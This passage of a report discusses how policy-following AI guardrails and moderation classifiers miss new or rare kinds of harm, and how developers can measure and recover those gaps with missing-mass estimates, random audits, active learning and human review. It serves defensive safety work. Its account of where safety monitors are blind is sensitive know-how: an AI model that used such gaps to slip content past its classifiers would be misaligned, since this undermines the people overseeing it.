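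OpenAI recommends this approach for emerging harms and for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier. It could remove much of the delay in the illustration above. A reviewer who noticed three gambling requests in the morning could write a rule and have the guardrail apply it the same day, without waiting for 27 more examples.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system and uses the term "alignment lag" for the time between a new safety requirement and the release of a retrained guardrail. The system avoids retraining by searching policy documents for relevant passages. One model then writes an argument that a text is harmful, another writes a defence of it, and a third decides. When the researchers replaced the safety policies with rules about vandalism on Wikipedia, the system classified 90 of 100 edits correctly. This is impressive for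 a task it was not built for, but the underlying models had probably learned about Wikipedia vandalism in pretraining, just as DeBERTa had about fraud.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models apply rules they cannot have seen before. They wrote policies for 1,000 conversations and asked each model to list every rule each conversation broke. The simplest policies had separate rules, and a harder set added exceptions and conditions. In the hardest set, the researchers rewrote the rules using invented concepts, which a model had to learn from the policy itself.

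GPT-5.5, the best model tested, gave exactly the right list for 54.0 percent of the simplest policies, 35.3 percent of those with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9 percent of those with invented concepts. The rewritten policies with invented concepts had the same structure as the second set, so the fall from 35.3 to 12.9 percent suggests that unfamiliar concepts are a serious obstacle. But real harms are rarely as strange as invented ones, and newer models may do better.

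Requiring an exact list is also a very strict standard. The policies averaged about 20 rules each. A model that judged 20 rules independently, with 97 percent accuracy on each, would get the whole list right only 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰). With 90 percent accuracy per rule, it would do so 12 percent of the time. For a developer who adds a single new rule, accuracy on that rule might therefore be much higher than the headline scores.

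In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an accuracy of 46.3 percent when it had to be right about several policies at once, slightly above the 43.2 percent of a much larger general model. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A written rule may therefore work best as a first defence while the developer collects enough cases to train a classifier.

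A model that works from a written policy still needs someone to write the rule for a new kind of abuse. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells developers to supply their own taxonomy, definitions and thresholds. This takes enough skill that OpenAI later published ready-made policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail with more than 80 built-in types of risk. Its operators can add new rules while it is running, but they first have to know what to add. *ConsisGuard* (2026), whose guardrail reasons from a written list of safety rules, acknowledges that gaps in the list can lead to failures.

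Suppose a policy covers hate, violence and self-harm but not emotional reliance. The guardrail could correctly apply every rule to a conversation in which someone gives up their friends for a chatbot, and mark it as safe. Its reasoning would look sound to a reviewer, because the mistake would be in the policy.

A developer could add a broad rule against anything that might seriously harm a person. This would probably catch some new harms, especially those that resemble familiar ones. But the labels would then depend on how the model interprets "harm", which a written policy should prevent, and the rule could also cause many false alarms. As a compromise, the developer could send anything that breaks only the broad rule to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. Reviewers could then write a specific rule when they saw a pattern.

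Reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its policy-reading model will check. These classifiers can also miss a new kind of abuse, and then the larger model never checks it, even after someone has written a rule against it.

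## How can missing harm categories be measured and recovered?

A guardrail that follows a written policy can apply only the rules in that policy, so developers need to find out which harms their taxonomy lacks. A statistical method can estimate how often such harms occur, provided that the labels keep unusual cases separate. Identifying the harms is harder, because the search methods that take the least effort rely on a model that already responds to the harm, and the other methods need a lot of human reading or outside reports.

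### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose people read 2,000 harm reports and sort them into as many kinds as they need, and 30 of those kinds come up exactly once. The missing mass is the probability that the next report belongs to a kind that is not in the sample at all. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of one-off kinds divided by the number of reports:

missing mass ≈ 30 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5 percent

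About one new report in 67 should therefore show a kind of harm that the readers have not yet seen.

This works because each of the 30 one-off reports has no match among the other 1,999. Any of them would have been the first of its kind if it had arrived last, so their share of the sample estimates how often a new report will be of a new kind. Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

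The estimate gives a probability, but a formula that Anne Chao published in 1984 gives a minimum number of missing kinds. It divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number seen exactly twice. If 30 kinds appeared once and 12 appeared twice, at least 30² ÷ 24, or about 38, kinds would still be missing. Neither formula shows what the missing harms are or how severe they might be, and both cover only harms that people report.

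### How far off the estimate can be

McAllester and Ortiz proved a limit on the error in 2003. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state it as follows. For n independent reports, with probability at least 1 − γ,

error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ n)

For 2,000 reports and 95 percent confidence (γ = 0.05), this comes to 0.114, or about 11 percentage points, so the true missing mass could be anywhere from 0 to about 13 percent. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take roughly 257,000 reports.

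The limit is very conservative because it has to hold for every possible mix of harms. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) calculated that the worst-case average squared error for n reports is about 0.62 ÷ n. For 2,000 reports, that is a typical error of at most 1.8 percentage points.

Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compared practical intervals that are approximate but much narrower. If N₁ kinds appear once and N₂ appear twice, one such 95 percent interval is

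N₁/n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ n

With 30 kinds seen once and 12 seen twice, the range is 0.8 to 2.2 percent. In simulations, this formula worked well when combined with a second formula for samples with very few such kinds.

It did less well on real tweets. Chang and colleagues randomly split the tweets of each of two celebrities into two parts and used one part to predict how many unfamiliar words the other would contain. The other part contained more than the interval allowed. They suggest that some topics come up in a single tweet and never again. Words within a tweet are also not independent, and harm reports can have the same problem. If a victim files the same complaint three times, a harm that happened once is no longer counted as a one-off, and the estimate is too low.

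### How model labels hide the gap

Suppose a labelling model sorts the same 2,000 reports using a fixed list and puts all 30 one-off cases into existing categories. No one-off kinds remain, so the estimate falls to zero, although 1.5 percent of future reports would still describe a new kind of harm. If the model also puts the kinds seen twice into existing categories, the formula that Chang and colleagues use for such samples gives an upper limit of 0.18 percent, about an eighth of the true figure, which would falsely reassure a developer.

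Models can also push the estimate up by using several names for the same thing. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for one attack, and a labeller that used all of them would appear to have found 29 separate kinds of attack.

A developer could measure the effect by having people and the model sort the same reports separately. If the estimated share of missing harms is 1.5 percent from the human labels and zero from the model's, the model's labels are hiding the gap. The people would need to be able to create new categories, because a fixed list would distort their estimate in the same way.

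The method also assumes that future reports come from the same distribution as past ones. This assumption fails when abusers switch approaches after a guardrail blocks them. Research on fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs, suggests that such changes can cause serious errors in the estimates. *STADS* (2018) uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper limit on the chance that a bug remains when testing has found none. But some fuzzing tools use earlier results to choose new inputs, so the distribution changes as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that standard estimators "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" in that case. An engineer who trusted them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

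Unlike fuzzing tools, abusers change their behaviour to avoid discovery, but the assumption fails for both. Recalculating the estimate each month from recent reports would help, but each month's sample would be smaller and the estimate less precise.

### Harms with too few examples

A harm seen once or twice may have a category but still too few examples to train or test a guardrail. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the missing mass to cover these cases. It defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of all kinds with fewer than τ examples, where τ is a chosen minimum. When τ is 1, this is the ordinary missing mass.

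Turing's method can estimate it for higher values of τ as well. Kinds seen exactly r times have a total probability of about (r + 1) × Nᵣ₊₁ ÷ n, where Nᵣ₊₁ is the number of kinds seen r + 1 times. Suppose the 2,000 reports include 30 kinds seen once, 12 seen twice and 8 seen three times. For a minimum of three examples, the blind-spot mass is

(30 + 2 × 12 + 3 × 8) ÷ 2,000 = 3.9 percent

About one in 26 future reports would concern a harm with fewer than three examples. If a guardrail were right on 40 percent of these reports and 95 percent of the rest, its overall accuracy would still be 92.9 percent.

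Pal and colleagues tested the idea on motion data from wearable sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, not on harms. In both datasets, states with fewer than five examples held about 95 percent of the probability, which they take as evidence that the problem is common across machine learning. But the figure depends heavily on how finely the data are divided. The blind-spot mass rose when they split 14 physical activities into 78 states by sensor tilt and movement intensity. Sorting only 275 admissions by detailed diagnosis code would also leave most codes with few examples.

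The calculations used each state's observed share of the data as its probability, so a state that never appeared had a probability of zero. The tests therefore measured how thin the data was for known states but did not check the estimate of unseen ones.

Pal and colleagues point out that merging states can lower the blind-spot mass but never raise it, so a coarse harm taxonomy gives a lower bound. For example, a dataset might have plenty of examples of cruelty to animals but none of poisoning, and this gap would be visible only if the taxonomy separated poisoning from beating. They also suggest weighting each state by its risk. A developer could use this to count severe harms more heavily, but only harms that someone has already described.

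### Checking a labeller on a known rare harm

Developers also need to know whether a labelling model misses a particular harm already on the list. The usual checks use too few examples to show this. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three human annotators and only 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the others. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators, after an allowance in its favour because human annotators cost more. At least one model passed on nine of ten datasets.

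The test compares average performance carefully, but a random set of 100 items has only a 1 percent chance of including a harm that occurs once in 10,000. Even including a few examples might not change the result. Suppose 2 of 100 items show the harm, every annotator labels all 100 correctly, and the model marks everything harmless. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, the model would pass easily. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for unbalanced labels, but a developer would still have to find examples of the harm to include.

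One solution is to sample likely cases of harm more heavily, then weight each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that does this to estimate how much rule-breaking content a platform's users see.

Suppose a model gives high scores to 10,000 of a million posts, and a developer checks 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the rest. Each high-scoring post in the sample stands for 10 posts, and each of the others stands for 990. If the developer finds 60 violations among the high-scoring posts and one among the rest, the estimated total is 60 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,590. If the sample had not included the one low-scoring violation, the estimate would have been 600. Sampling high-scoring posts more heavily therefore makes the estimate more precise only for harms that the model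 tends to score highly.

The labels also have to be right. The system in that study uses language models to label content and continually checks them against human judgement, because models, content and policies all change. If the model labels every dog-poisoning message as harmless, the estimated total for that harm will be zero however good the sampling is.

### Random audits of items marked safe

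The most direct way to find missed harms is to have people read a random sample of the items that a model marked safe. If a harm makes up a share p of those items, the number to read for a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one case is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The costs in the table assume $0.083 per item, which is what Hakimi and colleagues paid for each human label on short comments.

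| Frequency among items marked safe | Items to read | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $25,000 |

Long conversations would take much longer to read than short comments. The numbers also hold only if readers recognise every case. If they recognised half, they would have to read twice as many items. One case is not enough to train a guardrail. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least ten cases of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 items, people would have to read about 157,000.

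Some harm categories are very rare in real user traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation system. Of the user prompts sampled, 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent were hateful and threatening. At these rates, a random sample would need about 7,500 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one self-harm case, and about 17,600 to have the same chance of including a hateful threat.

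Random audits look more worthwhile when the aim is to find any unlisted harm rather than a particular one. Suppose 50 unlisted harms each occur once in 100,000 items. Together they occur once in 2,000, so 30,000 randomly chosen items would contain about 15 cases, most of them different harms. Readers would need to look for anything harmful, without a fixed list of categories. If they found nothing, that would suggest that any harm they would recognise occurs less than about once in 10,000 items.

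### Active learning

In active learning, a developer trains a classifier, uses it to choose which items people should label next, retrains it on the new labels and repeats the process. Markov and colleagues chose some items at random, some with a high score for a harm category, and some with a score near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They also limited how far large sources could dominate the sample.

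To test this, they started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 samples from OpenAI's traffic, and they picked about 2,000 of these for labelling. They also ran the same procedure with random selection. The table shows how often each harm appeared in the chosen samples, and the last two columns convert this into cases per 2,000.

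| Harm | Random selection | Active learning | Cases per 2,000, random | Cases per 2,000, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 | 128 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 | 13 |

Across all eight categories, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many cases for the same amount of labelling. The classifiers trained on these samples also improved more in every category. This is strong evidence that active learning helps with rare harms that have a name and some initial examples.

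However, all eight categories were on OpenAI's list from the start, so the experiment did not test novel harms. If the classifier gives a harm a score near zero, only the random part of the selection can find it, because the other parts pick examples with high or uncertain scores.

Suppose people can read 30,000 items, and a harm occurs once in 10,000. If all the items are random, they should include about three cases. If the classifier instead chooses 80 percent of the items, and the harm is 20 times as common among those, people should see about 49 cases. But if the classifier never selects the harm, they should see only 0.6 cases on average, all from the random items, with a 55 percent chance of seeing none. Reading more random items therefore helps people find harms that the classifier misses, but gives them fewer examples of those it detects.

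Google Research (2025) announced in August 2025 that high-quality labels had let it train models on up to 10,000 times less data while matching or improving their performance. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the method: a language model labels a large pool, software finds similar items with opposite labels, and experts label only those confusing cases. But if the first model marks every example of a new harm as safe, there may be no opposite labels nearby, and the experts will not see the harm.

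Hakimi and colleagues found no reliable advantage over random selection in a set of German comments, where about 22 percent of the filtered pool was hostile. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because random selection already finds many cases when a harm is that common. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared random audits, active learning and searches for unusual items on the same rare harms.

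### Searching for unusual items and for more of the same

A developer who does not know which harms are missing can sample items that differ from the training data, as SESG does with its novelty score. The developer can also choose a varied batch, so that one common topic does not fill it. *SIMILAR* (2021), a study of active learning for images, recommends choosing varied batches until rare classes are found. It also recommends looking for errors that recur in trial use, such as a detector that keeps missing bicycles at night.

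Sampling for variety takes more computing power than ranking items by a score, which is why Markov and colleagues did not try it. It also selects many odd but harmless items, such as text in an uncommon format, and can miss harms that look ordinary, like Sangfor's question about hot pot.

Finding more cases of a rare category is much easier once someone has found the first. Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues (2021), in *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search*, trained an image classifier with only one example of a rare traffic sign. They then ranked a large set of unlabelled images by the estimated probability of containing that sign. The probabilities were usually low, but enough of the top-ranked images contained the sign for the method to work. People labelled the top-ranked images, and the researchers retrained the classifier and found more examples in the next ranking.

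The same approach could help find rare harms because it ranks messages by score, even if no score passes a threshold. If a classifier gives a dog-poisoning message a 3 percent chance of being cruelty to animals and most other messages 0.01 percent, the message will appear near the top of the list. But abusive messages vary more than traffic signs, which have a fixed design, so one example may lead mainly to others with similar wording.

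Jaghouar and colleagues got similar results when they started from one synthetic image. Public datasets had few examples of self-harm, so Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write some to get started, varying details such as the narrator, the type of text and the writing level. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds, they created new examples based on real ones and had people label them, which noticeably improved the classifier. But performance fell when they added twice as much generated text as they had existing data, without checking its labels. Generated examples therefore seem most useful in modest numbers, when a person has first described the harm and people check the labels.

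### An "unclear" label in place of "safe"

A developer can also replace a fallback label such as "No" with "unclear" and send the items that get this label to people.

Models may not use the option if guessing scores better. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer usually scores no lower than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points.

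With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a labelling model is 80 percent sure that a message is safe, answering "safe" has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so "unclear", which scores 0, is better. At 95 percent, the expected score is 0.5, and "safe" is better. Kalai and colleagues designed this scoring rule for benchmarks and did not test it on harm labels.

Having people review the conversations a model marks "unclear" could find many more cases of a rare harm than a random audit. Suppose a model marks 2 percent of a million conversations "unclear", and these include half of the 100 cases of a rare harm. People would read 20,000 conversations and see 50 cases, compared with about two in a random audit of the same size.

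An "unclear" label would not recover harms that the model confidently misreads. Casanova and colleagues found that models' stated confidence stayed high even when the prompt contained the wrong definition of hate speech. GPT-4 also tended not to choose "none-of-them" for bank questions, which is another reason to check how often a model uses an "unclear" label before relying on it. Developers could also send people the items whose labels change when the prompt contains different examples. Lu and Smith found that such changes were a better sign of mistakes than an uncertain probability.

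### Keeping the texts

None of these methods can recover a harm from texts that the developer has deleted. If a developer has kept a random sample of a million conversations and someone then identifies a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the sample should contain about 100 cases.

Relabelling an archive of a million short comments would cost only about $1,100 at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2. The items that a pipeline rejects are also worth keeping. For example, the roughly 800,000 samples dropped from DT-Guard during checking are a good place to look for harms that GLM-5.1 misread.

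Developers can also check old labels without waiting for a new category. Markov and colleagues regularly split their training data in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other. They flagged items whose score didn't match the existing label. People checked some of the flagged items, and if more than 30 percent of those had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged items. This method catches scattered mistakes better than consistent ones. If both halves contain the same wrong label for coded insults, both models will learn it and the insults won't be flagged.

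The main drawback of an archive is the risk to privacy, since it may hold people's most sensitive conversations. OpenAI masked personal information before labelling, but masking can miss details and may remove context that shows why a message is harmful. A developer could keep a small random sample for longer and delete the rest, but a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about one case of a harm that occurs in one in 10,000.

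### People outside the labelling pipeline

Human teams can look for harms without starting from the model's labels. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues had staff try to make each new version of the company's moderation model fail before release. Staff found, for example, that the model gave high hate scores to texts containing a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets. It also failed to tell hatred of black people from a dislike of black cats. These were mostly false alarms on a known category, but people could search for missing categories in the same way. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach did not scale well.

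Two teams that work separately can also estimate how many kinds of harm both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all kinds, the total would be 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25. The teams found 23 different kinds between them, so about two would be missing. This assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent. If both overlook the same slang, the estimate will be too low, so the teams should differ in background, language and experience.

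User reports are another way to find missing categories. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) describes how moderators review posts that users or automated systems flag, and notes that harmful content changes as new conspiracy theories and dangerous challenges become popular. A user can report one of these before any classifier has an example of it.

Reports work less well for private conversations with chatbots than for social platforms, where the target of abuse can often see the post. Someone who asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog has no reason to report the conversation, and the neighbour does not know it exists. Evidence of such harms is more likely to come afterwards, from police, vets or victims. Users can report harms they suffer directly, such as bad safety advice, but someone who relies on a chatbot emotionally may not see that reliance as a problem.

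Victims' groups can fill some of these gaps because they hear from many people and may notice a pattern that no single message reveals. Public incident databases, which collect accounts of harm involving AI, let a developer learn from failures at other companies. Social media posts can also reveal harms, such as the grief over lost AI companions in the Reddit taxonomy. All these sources over-represent harms that people recognise and feel able to discuss, and a harm that gets press coverage may dominate a database while others are missing from it. They are therefore much more useful for discovering a category than for estimating how common it is. A developer also has to turn each account into a definition and search for matching texts, because a report may describe an injury without including the conversation that led to it.

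### What human labelling misses and costs

Markov and colleagues warn that accuracy on random items can hide the harms an annotator misses, just as it hides those a model misses. For each category, they instead checked 10 items that annotators had labelled harmful, to find false alarms, and 10 that the model gave a probability of harm above 50 percent, to find misses. This is far more informative for the same effort. However, it can reveal a miss only if the model rated the item as probably harmful, so a second person still needs to audit a random sample for harms that both the annotator and the model may have missed.

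Vague instructions cause further errors. OpenAI met regularly with its annotators to discuss borderline cases, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. This made the labels more consistent, but consistency does not help with a harm that the instructions leave out. Annotators who closely follow a precise list may be less likely to mention harms not on it, unless the form asks them to.

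Experts can correct some mistakes. Hakimi and colleagues had a specialist relabel 120 of their German comments without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The specialist agreed with the crowd's majority on 88 percent of the comments and on 96 percent of those where the crowd was unanimous. Disagreement among annotators therefore helps identify which items need an expert. But sending experts only the disputed items would miss some errors, since the specialist also disagreed with 4 percent of the unanimous labels.

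Reading tens of thousands of mostly harmless items is also tedious, and a tired reader could easily miss the one case in 10,000 that the audit is meant to find. Calderon and colleagues list fatigue and misread guidelines among the human weaknesses that language models avoid. A developer can estimate how many harmful items readers miss by mixing known harmful examples into the sample. If readers catch 15 of 20, their recall is about 75 percent, and an audit that needed 30,000 items would need about 40,000. Recall on a new kind of harm could be lower, because the test examples have to come from known harms.
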